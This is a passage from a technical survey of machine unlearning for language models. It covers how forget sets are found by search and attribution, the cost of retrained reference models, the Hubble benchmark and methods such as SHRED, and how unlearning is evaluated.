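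For "Never Gonna Give You Up", coverage is 94.2% at 5-grams and 56.4% at 25-grams, with matches in at least 147 documents. Unrelated texts rarely share 25 words in a row by chance, so more than half of the song probably comes from real copies or long quotations. The 38 percentage points covered at 5-grams but not at 25-grams could be short quotations or everyday phrases, and coverage alone doesn't show which. These figures are for Dolmino, a corpus that the developers of the Olmo models use late in pretraining. It mixes instruction data, code and worked reasoning, so it is an unlikely source of pop lyrics.

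Footprints grow in two ways, which the researchers call outward and inward diffusion. In outward diffusion, people copy and quote a work after its release. For example, Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on December 31, 2024. In the January 2025 web crawl, every word of it was already part of a matching run of at least 50 words, and some of these runs occurred more than 10,000 times.

In inward diffusion, a new work takes up language that was already in the corpus. "Red Terror", also by The Weeknd, was released after Dolmino's knowledge cutoff of December 2024, but it has about 20% coverage at 7-grams in Dolmino. The song quotes a poem from 1910. If the song's publisher asks for its removal, a curator who collects every match will also collect the poem.

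The probability of recitation tends to peak where matches are densest, typically in choruses and famous lines. Jha and colleagues use this as a diagnostic and do not claim that any particular document caused a completion. A chorus is both widely quoted and repeated within the song, and the comparison cannot show which matters more.

It is also unclear what to remove from a mixed document. If a sandwich review quotes a line from a song, the song's publisher has a claim only on that line. Deleting the whole review would also remove the reviewer's own text, but deleting only the line requires finding exactly where it starts and ends.

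### How search tools find text and what they miss

Searching web-scale text is no longer the main obstacle. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) built tools to count and search more than 35 terabytes of training text. They found that about half of the 930 million documents in RedPajama, a public corpus, were duplicates, so a search that stops at the first copy of a text will often miss others.

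CleanSlate tests two kinds of search. One is BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a longer passage scores lower for the same matches. Jha and colleagues split the corpus into segments of up to 2,000 characters, ignore capitalization and very common words, and keep the 100 highest-scoring segments for each work.

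BM25 can find a lyrics page with typing errors because most of the words still match. But it ignores word order, so a different song with a similar vocabulary may also score well. A restaurant review that quotes one line shares few words with the whole song, so it will probably rank below the different song's page.

Infini-gram finds exact strings using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. In "to be or not to be", for example, the two positions where "to be" begins are next to each other in the list. Because sorting groups all occurrences of a string in this way, a program can find and count them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, without reading the whole corpus.

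A full suffix array takes several times as much storage as the text itself. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the index to 44% of the size of the corpus. It keeps only every 32nd entry of the array and recovers the others when needed from a compressed, reordered copy of the text. Indexing 46 terabytes took 50 days on a single machine. Counting how often a short string occurs takes less than half a second, while a string of 1,000 characters takes up to 25 seconds.

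CleanSlate's curator uses this index to find the 100 longest stretches of a song that occur anywhere in the corpus. The method resembles that of *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool that traces a model's output back to matching training text. A changed capital letter, an extra space or a different comma breaks the match, and the search misses translations and paraphrases entirely.

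Small changes to code can make its source harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name splits a long match into short pieces that many other files also contain, so the true source no longer ranks first. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a standard ranking measure when snippets were longer than 15 tokens. A substituted name or misheard word in lyrics would split matches in the same way.

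Both searches also return text that is not part of the work. CleanSlate takes its 200-character training examples from anywhere in a segment retrieved by BM25, and from around the middle of a match found by exact search. If that match is a short quotation in the sandwich review, the model may learn to forget a sentence about the sandwich.

### What the forget sets did to the models

Jha and colleagues ran the searches on Dolmino, and also ran BM25 on a sample of about 11% of Olmo's main pretraining corpus. They tested six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. As a stress test, they skipped the search and gave the unlearning method all the windows of the requested works, including the ones used for scoring. A real curator could not count on having a forget set that matches the test so closely.

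With SimNPO as the unlearning method, the three searches gave similar results. On average over the six models, unlearning removed between 20.5% and 21.6% of the extractable windows in the requested works, and between 23.4% and 26.2% of those in works nobody had asked to remove. The results varied widely between models. With BM25 on the pretraining sample, Olmo-3-32B lost 43.1% of the requested windows and 30.8% of the others, while Olmo-3-7B lost 1.0% and 2.9%. Llama-3.1-8B lost a larger share of the windows in the other works (51.2%) than in the requested ones (28.9%).

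Using the test windows themselves suppressed the requested works by 99.4% on average, but it also suppressed the other works by 86.3%. Accuracy on the questions about content fell by 6.5 percentage points, and general ability fell by an average of 5.5 points across six exams. Knowing exactly which text the test would use was therefore not enough to remove only the requested works.

On three of the models, the researchers tested each of three unlearning methods with every forget set. SimNPO and UNDIAL lower the probability of the forget text, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of it. Each cell of the table gives the percentage reduction in extractable windows, first for the requested works and then for all other works.

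| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining sample | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| BM25, Dolmino | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
| Exact search, Dolmino | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| Test windows | 100.0 / 84.9 | 100.0 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

The same BM25 forget sets gave 10.5% suppression under SimNPO and 98.2% under UNDIAL. A conference abstract of *What to Forget in Unlearning?* reports that retrieved forget sets often lead to weak suppression, but the full comparison shows that this depends on the method. The gap might be much smaller with other settings, because UNDIAL made two passes over the forget set and SimNPO made only one. SimNPO also gave its forgetting term an eighth of the weight of its retaining term, while UNDIAL weighted the two equally.

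RMU's averages are not representative of any of the three models. With BM25 on the pretraining sample, RMU suppressed 97.0% of the requested windows in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered the model's general ability by 38.5 points. It had almost no effect on the other two models.

UNDIAL with the test windows left general ability unchanged on average and lowered accuracy on the content questions by only 2.6 points, yet it removed 84.1% of the extractable windows in the other works. The model had apparently lost its tendency to recite but kept most of its knowledge. Jha and colleagues suggest that the effect spread because the works share supporting text in the corpus. Consistent with this, SimNPO with the test windows suppressed 99.5% of the other songs' windows but only 66.9% of the other books', and songs share far more stock phrases than books do. Another possible explanation is that the retain data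 consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages, so nothing in training rewarded the model for continuing to recite other lyrics. A run with lyrics in the retain set would help separate the two explanations.

The forget sets also differed in size, and a larger set means more updates to the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, there were 2,901 BM25 windows from the pretraining sample, 6,350 from Dolmino, and 8,513 test windows. When the researchers doubled the request to 100 works, suppression with SimNPO and BM25 on Dolmino rose from 16.7% to 38.8%. But size does not explain everything. For Qwen3-8B, there were only 1.6 times as many test windows as Dolmino windows, yet suppression under SimNPO was 100% with the test windows and 2.3% with the Dolmino windows. For Olmo-3-32B, the ratio was more than 10 to 1, so the effect of size is harder to rule out.

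CleanSlate starts from a realistic request and uses natural text, but it is not a web-scale unlearning benchmark. Its 6,350 windows of roughly 50 tokens each total about 320,000 tokens, less than the whole of TOFU. The search corpora belong to the Olmo family, so for the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models they are only a proxy for the real training data. CleanSlate also lacks a retrained reference model. A model trained without the 50 works would still complete some of their windows, as "Drive" shows, so 100% suppression may be more than correct removal would produce, though the right figure is unknown. However, it seems very unlikely that leaving out 50 works would eliminate over 80% of a model's recitations from thousands of others.

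### What a model still completes after the matches are gone

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) retrained models after removing text by exact search. They first pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. They then deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred in the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

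The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers searched the original corpus for text similar to a random sample of these completed sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. Many of their printed examples come from templates. One website uses the same template for its page on the origin and coat of arms of the Irish McSweeney family and its page on the Ragsdales. If the McSweeney page is deleted, the model can still fill the name into the pattern it learned from the other pages.

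A stricter filter catches more of these copies but also deletes more unrelated text. The researchers repeated the experiment, this time removing every 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target. Only about 1% of the sequences survived in the retrained model, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

| Shortest match that triggers deletion | Share of the corpus kept |
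|---|---|
| 50 tokens (the exact sequence) | 99.95% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% |
| 5 tokens | 69% |

The strictest filter deletes about 10 billion tokens to remove sequences whose exact copies total only about 17 million tokens. No developer would accept a forget set that large for such a request.

The 40% figure may not apply to songs. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same removal for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and found that the passages the model had memorised were especially often software licences and other boilerplate, which have many near-copies. An obscure poem has fewer near-copies on the web than a software licence, but a hit song may have more.

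Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn a text from damaged copies alone. They took passages of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have seen and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. They replaced about half of the tokens with random ones in some versions and randomly changed the case of letters in others. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce the original after fine-tuning on the versions with replaced tokens. An exact search of this training data would not have found the passage. The test is artificial, since a web corpus seldom holds hundreds of differently damaged copies of one text, but misheard lyrics and careless transcriptions are milder examples of such damage.

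Retraining without the forget set is perfect unlearning by definition, but here the retrained model still produced two fifths of the outputs because the forget set was too narrow. If an edited model still recites a line, the unlearning method may have failed, or it may have correctly removed a forget set that omitted the near-copies.

### Asking which documents caused an output

Search finds text that resembles the output, whereas a developer would like to know which documents the output depends on. Data attribution tries to estimate this. One approach, the influence function, asks what would happen if training had given a document $d$ slightly more weight. For a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the model's loss on a passage $z$, which is high when the model finds the passage improbable, changes by approximately

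$$-\epsilon\,\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(d)$ is the direction in which the document pushes the model's parameters, and $\nabla L(z)$ is the corresponding direction for the passage. $H$ is the Hessian, the impractically large table of second derivatives. If the result is strongly negative, the document made the passage more probable and belongs in the forget set, even if the two share no wording.

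The calculation needs a gradient for every candidate document, and computing one takes about as much work as training on that document once. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing each gradient takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a corpus the size of RedPajama would need about 15 million terabytes. Researchers can compress the gradients and approximate the Hessian, but this loses some accuracy. Datamodels, another approach, predict an output from which examples were in the training set, but fitting them requires training many models on different subsets. Jha and colleagues call applying such methods to removal requests on trillion-token corpora an open challenge.

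Duplicates would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power. If 500 pages contain the same chorus, each has an influence close to zero, and a curator that ranks documents one at a time could miss them all. It would have to estimate the effect of removing them as a group, and there are far too many possible groups to try.

### Forget sets written by the model itself

When only the developer can see the corpus, a curator can prompt the model for what it has learned and use the output as the forget set. Xu and colleagues do this in *From Domains to Instances* with BiForget, a system that prompts the model to list concepts from a domain such as Harry Potter and write passages about each. It then tries to extract more with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around refusals, and by selecting question-answer pairs to which the model assigns unusually high probability. The Harry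 Potter set took five hours on one graphics processor and was half the size of the set made from the novels.

On the biosecurity questions in WMDP, RMU lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 26.5% with the generated text and to 28.4% with the benchmark's official documents. The generated text also did less damage to general knowledge. On cybersecurity, the official documents worked better. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, which makes the text it generates on that subject less faithful.

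These tests do not measure how much of the model's knowledge the generated text covers. *Confess What You Know* measured this on TOFU, where researchers know which facts the model learned. Its system, CONFS, prompts the model to recall everything about a person, splits the answers into single facts, asks follow-up questions and drops answers the model does not repeat consistently. For 20 invented authors with 400 question-answer pairs, CONFS produced 300 pairs. These pairs matched 38% of the facts the model had learned, and 43% of the pairs were correct matches. A simpler procedure modelled on the RWKU benchmark wrote 4,000 pairs but recovered only 16% of the facts.

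The matching rule was strict, because a single generated pair had to cover an entire original answer. In more than half of the misses, CONFS had found part of the answer, so 38% understates its coverage. Still, the model had learned these facts in a recent fine-tuning run and could repeat them almost perfectly when asked the original questions. Facts from a few old web pages would probably be harder to extract.

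*Confess What You Know* also tests what happens to facts that a forget set omits. The researchers taught a model ten facts about each of 20 authors, then used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.995 to 0.31 for the five facts targeted for removal and from 0.996 to 0.62 for the other five. It fell to 0.66 for authors nobody had asked to remove. The drop was about as large for the omitted facts as for unrelated ones, which suggests general damage to the model rather than targeted forgetting.

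The opposite error, listing facts the model never learned, is also harmful. When the researchers added five such facts per author, the probability for unrelated authors dropped to 0.41. Gradient ascent had nothing specific to remove for these facts, so its updates mostly damaged other knowledge. A person who lists everything about herself to be safe may therefore make the result worse.

Generated text may be enough for a developer who only wants to stop an output. It is less useful for a request to remove training data, because it does not identify any document in the corpus. The developer therefore does not know what to delete before retraining, and cannot produce the reference model needed to check the result.

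## Obtaining a model that never saw the data

A developer who has chosen a forget set and still has the training corpus could obtain the retrained reference by removing the forget set and training a new model on the rest. Retraining is so expensive that researchers usually do without this reference, and some have looked for cheaper substitutes.

### What testers cannot know without it

Suppose a newspaper asks for the removal of its archive, and the edited model still answers 40% of the questions about the paper's articles. Whether the removal worked depends on how a model trained without the archive would score. That model might also answer 40% if other papers covered the same events, in which case the removal would be complete. If it would answer only 10%, much of the archive's influence remains in the edited model.

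The score an unlearned model should get depends on how much of the removed information can be inferred from the rest of the corpus. For facts in Wikipedia articles, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses a retrained model to separate "unique" facts, which that model gets wrong, from "inferred" ones, which it still gets right. Unlearning should remove only the unique facts.

The right score also depends on exactly what the developer deletes. Liu and colleagues had to pretrain a separate model for each of their filters to find out how much it could still recite.

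A retrained model can also show that a test is too weak. If the test cannot distinguish the original model from the retrained one, a method that changes nothing will pass it. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses retraining to check whether an evaluator can miss a deletion even when the unlearning was exact.

### The price of one training run

A common rule estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $T$:

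$$C \approx 6NT$$

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens therefore takes $6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (5 \times 10^{11}) = 2.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. With 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's corpus, it takes $7.2 \times 10^{23}$.

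How long this takes depends on the hardware. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Hubble model on 100 billion tokens in 7,620 chip-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia processor. They estimate that the run took $5.0 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or about 182 trillion per second for each chip. The other rows of the table are estimates that assume the same speed, and the last column assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

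| Model and corpus | Operations | A100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 7,620 (measured) | $15,000 |
| 8 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²² | 37,000 | $73,000 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.1 million | $2.2 million |
| 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 56 million | $111 million |

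The number of hours in the last row is probably too low, because training on thousands of chips at once tends to be less efficient. Newer chips would need fewer hours in every row.

A well-funded university group could afford the run in the second row, which would take a little over three weeks on the 64 chips that Wei and colleagues used. The run in the third row would take almost two years on the same chips. A developer would need about 1,000 chips running continuously to finish it within the 45 days that California allows for a deletion request.

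Unlearning takes far less computing than retraining. *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Yao, Chien and colleagues, 2024) compares the two for Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Retraining it would take $1.08 \times 10^{23}$ operations. One pass of gradient ascent over 2,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens takes $2.95 \times 10^{17}$, about 370,000 times fewer.

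### Why one reference is not enough

Each forget set needs its own reference model, so the compute required grows with the number of requests. Repeating even the 500-billion-token run for 100 separate requests would take 3.7 million A100 hours. A model trained without two newspapers' archives is not a proper reference for removing only one of them, because the other paper's articles may cover the same events. If two forget sets are unrelated, a single run that leaves out both might serve as the reference for each. *Train Once, Answer All* relies on a similar independence to fit many experiments into one pretraining run.

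Researchers also have to decide whether "trained in the same way" means training on a shorter corpus or replacing the removed text. Liu and colleagues deleted the targeted sequences, which shortened the corpus, while *Train Once, Answer All* substituted other text. The choice hardly matters for a few million tokens but could matter for a forget set that makes up several percent of the corpus.

Random differences between runs on the same corpus are another reason to train more than one reference. To study this variation, the team behind *PolyPythias* (2025) trained 45 additional models, nine for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five models of each size and compared their predictions using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

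$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_{s} p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ and $p'(s)$ are the probabilities two models give the next token $s$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two probabilities match for every token.

The models became more alike while learning how common each word is, then moved apart as they began to use context. Later the larger ones slowly grew more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they disagreed more on rare tokens after training than before.

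This is a problem for unlearning because removal requests tend to concern names, dates and distinctive phrases. Suppose one reference model gives a person's true birthplace a probability of 0.02 and a second gives it 0.09. If an edited model gives it 0.06, that is three times the first reference's value but within the range of the two. A fair test of a single fact therefore needs several references, and training three would take three times the compute of training one. The problem may be smaller in large models, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement improved with size, but their largest model had only 410 million parameters.

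Scores on broad exams vary much less. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on standard tests, although their scores on one grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. A single reference model may be enough to check whether unlearning has preserved general ability.

### Unseen text as a substitute

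Yao and colleagues avoided retraining. They wanted to remove real pretraining data, so they asked companies with open models for samples. Only the developers of Yi-6B responded. Yao and colleagues drew three forget sets from that sample: 500 scientific papers, 2,000 code files from GitHub and 100 books. The books alone filled about 3,000 chunks of up to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 12 million tokens.

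As a substitute for retraining, they test the original model on unseen text of the same kind as the forget set. The forget set is a tiny part of the corpus, so a model retrained without it should be nearly identical to the original, and should perform on the forget set much as the original does on other unseen text of that kind. For this text, they collected papers from August 2023, code uploaded in November 2023 and 50 recent books.

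They measured performance mainly by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. They then adjusted each unlearning method's learning rate until perplexity on the forget set came close to the target. The table shows the results for gradient ascent, including the share of tokens the model predicted correctly.

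| Forget set | Perplexity before | Target | After | Accuracy before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3.65 | 3.69 | 3.70 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| Code | 2.40 | 3.42 | 3.53 | 80.7% | 72.9% | 78.2% |
| Books | 7.62 | 10.11 | 9.64 | 55.3% | 50.7% | 52.5% |

For the papers, there was almost nothing to unlearn, because the model predicted unseen papers nearly as well as the ones it had trained on. For code, perplexity slightly overshot its target, but accuracy moved only about a third of the way to its own. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can reach its target while most predictions stay the same. If one token in 20 became about 1,200 times less probable and the rest didn't change, perplexity would rise from 2.40 to the target of 3.42.

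Some of the methods also damaged related skills. When Yao and colleagues combined gradient ascent on the code with ordinary training on other code, the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 16.5% to 2.4%.

The target is uncertain because the unseen text is newer. Recent code uses new libraries, and recent books mention new people and events, so some of the extra perplexity probably comes from the date. A well-known older book also has reviews and quotations elsewhere in the corpus, which would help a retrained model predict it. The correct perplexity for such a book is probably between 7.62 and 10.11. The target is also an average over many documents, so it can't be used to determine whether a model should still know a particular fact after unlearning.

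The date also distorts membership inference, a test that uses a model's predictions to infer whether a text was in its training data. The usual score is the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yao and colleagues got 0.82 for code before unlearning and 0.74 after gradient ascent. A properly retrained model could score above the 0.5 they treat as ideal if older code is easier to predict than newer code.

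### How Hubble plants its text

Wei and colleagues dealt with the problem of dates by choosing at random which texts to train a model on. Hubble, which they released in October 2025, has eight core models, one for every combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The standard models train on filtered web text alone, while the perturbed models train on the same text with extra passages inserted.

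The inserted texts represent three risks. For copyright, they are 1,000-character passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books, passages from recent Wikipedia articles, and pairs of paraphrased sentences, with only one sentence from each pair added to the corpus. For privacy, they are invented biographies, court cases and chats. The invented biographies list details such as a birthplace, university, email address and identification number, with names and universities chosen to fit the person's nationality. The third group is questions and answers from standard language model benchmarks, inserted to study what happens when a model has seen the test in advance.

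Each text went into the corpus a randomly chosen number of times: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. On the real web, the most copied texts may also be simpler or more famous, so nobody can tell whether a model memorised them because of the copies. Random assignment removes the link between the number of copies and these other traits. The texts with zero copies also provide a comparison within the same model, because apart from being left out, they differ from the others only by chance.

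To keep the counts accurate, Wei and colleagues first searched the web text for existing copies. For each passage of more than 40 tokens, they deleted any document that contained a matching stretch half the passage's length. Exam questions are often too short for this, so they dropped any question that already appeared in the corpus. In all, they removed 7,540 web documents, less than 0.002% of the total.

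They then inserted each text whole between two ordinary documents and otherwise kept the training sequence as close as possible to that of the standard model. Counting repeats, the insertions total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. The standard and perturbed models scored about the same on general exams.

The project used about 200,000 A100 hours. At the speeds Wei and colleagues report for their final setup, the core and additional experimental models would account for roughly 126,000 of those hours. Much of the rest probably went into trial runs, which anyone planning a similar project should allow for.

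### What the Hubble models memorised

How much there is to unlearn depends on when the texts appeared in training, as well as on how much a larger corpus dilutes them. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts present for only part of training. If the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. If they appeared only in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. A forget set of documents from early in training might therefore need very little unlearning, but a developer would need records of the training order to know when the documents appeared.

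Three further models each received only one type of text, either copyright, privacy or exam texts. On that type, each behaved much like the model that had received everything. This suggests that one pair of models can serve several unrelated forget sets.

Membership inference on Hubble avoids the problem with dates. The table gives the score of a simple test that labels a text as training data if the model predicts it easily. All the models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

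| Model and text | 1 copy | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, book passages | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion parameters, biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 billion parameters, book passages | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 billion parameters, biographies | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 8-billion-parameter standard model, book passages | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

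The last row is a control. The standard model saw none of these passages, so any real difference from chance (0.5) would mean the groups differ in some way other than training. The scores stay close to 0.5.

When a document appears only once, the test is barely better than guessing, even for the larger model, and the best of the four tests that Wei and colleagues tried scored no higher than 0.58 on any type of text. A developer could leave such a document untouched, and this kind of test would be unlikely to detect this. With 64 copies, the test is nearly perfect for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

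### Unlearning on Hubble

Wei and colleagues built their unlearning test, HubbleUnlearning, from texts with 256 copies, where there is clearly something to remove. They used the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus, with invented biographies and passages from unpopular books as the texts. Half of these texts formed the forget set, called Unlearn. The other half, called Keep, contained near neighbours that the model should still remember. A third set, Unseen, contained texts with zero copies.

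An ideal method would make the model behave like the standard model on the Unlearn texts and leave its behaviour on the other two sets unchanged. Wei and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token on book passages. For biographies, they checked whether the model could choose the correct personal detail from several options, given the preceding text.

The researchers tested RMU, representation rerouting (RR) and SatImp. RMU and RR change the model's internal representation of the forget text. SatImp lowers the probability of the forget text, weighting some tokens more than others. With each method, the researchers also trained the model on Wikipedia text to preserve general knowledge, and they tried up to 54 combinations of settings per method.

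None of the methods reached the target, though SatImp came closest. All of them moved the model towards the standard model on the Unlearn texts, but they also damaged its performance on the Keep and Unseen texts. Using the Keep texts themselves as retain data didn't change the overall pattern, and RMU and RR did worse. The methods seem to have made the model worse at handling a whole type of text instead of removing the selected examples.

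But the standard model is an imperfect reference. A true reference would have trained on the perturbed corpus without the Unlearn half, so it would still have seen many other biographies written to the same template. Wei and colleagues report that perturbed models assign higher probability even to unseen biographies than standard models do, because they have learned the template. A method that lowers the probability of the Unlearn biographies to the standard model's level may therefore remove too much. The perturbed model's results on the Unseen biographies would be a better target and require no extra training run.

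### A newer method on the same models

In May 2026, Hu, Rostami and colleagues used Hubble to test SHRED, an unlearning method that needs no retain data. It relies on the observation that the lowest-probability tokens in a memorised sentence tend to be names, dates and other specific details, while the rest is ordinary language. SHRED runs the original model over the forget text and selects the half of the tokens with the lowest probabilities. At those positions, it removes the memorised token from the model's predictions and rescales the remaining probabilities. It keeps the original predictions everywhere else, then trains the model to match the resulting predictions. UNDIAL is similar but lowers the memorised token's probability at every position.

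The table shows how much the models' continuations overlapped with the original text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues use the standard model as the retrained target.

| Model | Biographies | Book passages |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed model, before unlearning | 1.000 | 0.197 |
| Standard model (target) | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| SHRED | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.394 | 0.176 |
| SimNPO | 0.835 | 0.226 |
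| RMU | 0.850 | 0.192 |
| NPO | 0.964 | 0.184 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.174 |

On the biographies, SHRED almost matched the target, while several established methods removed very little. The book passages are much less informative because the model reproduced little of them even before unlearning, which left a gap of only 0.028 between the starting point and the target. On these passages, SHRED did no better than gradient ascent.

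These results do not show whether SHRED solves the problem that Wei and colleagues found, because Hu and colleagues did not test the Keep texts. They measured collateral damage on Hubble only with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores were 0.501 before unlearning and between 0.496 and 0.512 afterward for all the methods, so the exam hardly distinguished methods that removed a lot from those that removed almost nothing. MMLU is also an odd choice for these models because Hubble's inserted texts include MMLU questions with their answers.

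Other results in the same paper suggest that the model may have lost knowledge closely related to what it was meant to forget. On the news half of MUSE, SHRED reduced word-for-word recall of the forget articles from 0.584 to 0.202, close to the retrained model's 0.208. But the score for knowledge of the retained articles also fell, from 0.552 to 0.389, while the retrained model scored 0.550.

Hu and colleagues also used a retrained model to interpret a relearning test, which checks how quickly removed knowledge returns when the model trains further. They trained several unlearned models on 40 of the 400 question-answer pairs in TOFU's largest forget set. This raised the average probability of the correct answers by 0.15 in the model unlearned with SHRED, 0.47 with NPO and 0.67 with RMU. In the retrained model, which had never seen any of the pairs, it rose by 0.05. About a third of the rise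 with SHRED could therefore be ordinary learning from the 40 pairs, and the rest suggests that some of the old knowledge remained.

Each SHRED run on an 8-billion-parameter model took 16 to 36 hours on one A100. Retraining such a model on Hubble's larger corpus would take at least 1,000 times as long on the same chip.

### What planted text lacks

Hubble comes closer to a web-scale unlearning benchmark than the fine-tuning tests, because its models learned the forget set during pretraining on a known corpus. But its planted texts differ from natural web data in ways that make removal easier to define and probably easier to carry out.

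The most obvious difference is that the planted copies are identical, whereas a popular text spreads on the web through quotations, summaries and altered versions, as the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" did. Wei and colleagues deleted documents with long matches to the planted texts, so their list of insertions covers nearly everything a curator would need to find. The web corpus had also already gone through a filter that removes duplicates, which would normally catch 256 exact copies of a passage. Natural repetition in a filtered corpus consists mostly of near-copies that the filter missed.

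Wei and colleagues tested part of this difference by training two models on differently worded versions of each biography. When a question gave all the other details about a person, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing one 89% of the time, while the model trained on exact copies did so 100% of the time. But when the question gave only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better on biographies that appeared many times in training. Varied wording seems to make facts easier to retrieve with new questions, so facts from natural text may be harder to remove than Hubble's main test suggests. The published unlearning test does not use the models trained on paraphrases.

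The invented people also appear nowhere else. A real person's biography overlaps with news reports, lists of graduates and other people's life stories, and an unlearning method has to preserve the information in those sources. The book passages are a partial exception, because people discuss popular books online. Wei and colleagues therefore expected models to memorise passages from popular books better, but they found no noticeable difference in the smaller models and only a slight one in the larger. How widely a text is discussed may matter less for reciting a passage than for answering questions about it.

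The forget sets are also small. Even if every inserted token in Hubble belonged to a text with 256 copies, those texts would contain only about 312,000 distinct tokens, and the forget sets use at most half of them. The forget sets are therefore smaller than the whole of TOFU and several hundred times smaller than the archive of a publisher with 100,000 articles.

A pair of Hubble models can serve as a reference only for texts that the researchers chose before training. If a newspaper asked to remove an article already in the web corpus, the standard model would not help, because it trained on that article too.

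## Measuring whether the data is gone

An evaluator who has a model retrained without the forget set can compare the edited model with it. Most evaluators don't have one, so they check the edited model for traces of the forget set. They usually start with plain questions, then question the model harder, train it further and compress it, and finally look for damage to its other abilities. An edited model can pass several of these checks and fail the next.

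### Direct questions

The simplest check is to ask the model about the removed material in plain words. Multiple-choice questions are popular because a program can score them, but Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, warns that they often overstate success because they ignore what the model writes. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, describe such a case, in which a model edited with NPO got 26% of WMDP's biosecurity questions right, about the rate for guessing among four options. When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. In free text it wrote gibberish. The model scored low because it could no longer answer properly, which doesn't make it equivalent to a model that never learned the subject.

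It also matters how testers obtain the reply. Most of them have the model pick its most probable token at every step, which gives the same reply each time. Deployed chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a removed answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each reply, a single reply will almost always look clean, but the chance of at least one leak in 128 replies is $1 - 0.99^{128}$, or about 72%. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore measure the expected worst case among $k$ replies,

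$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

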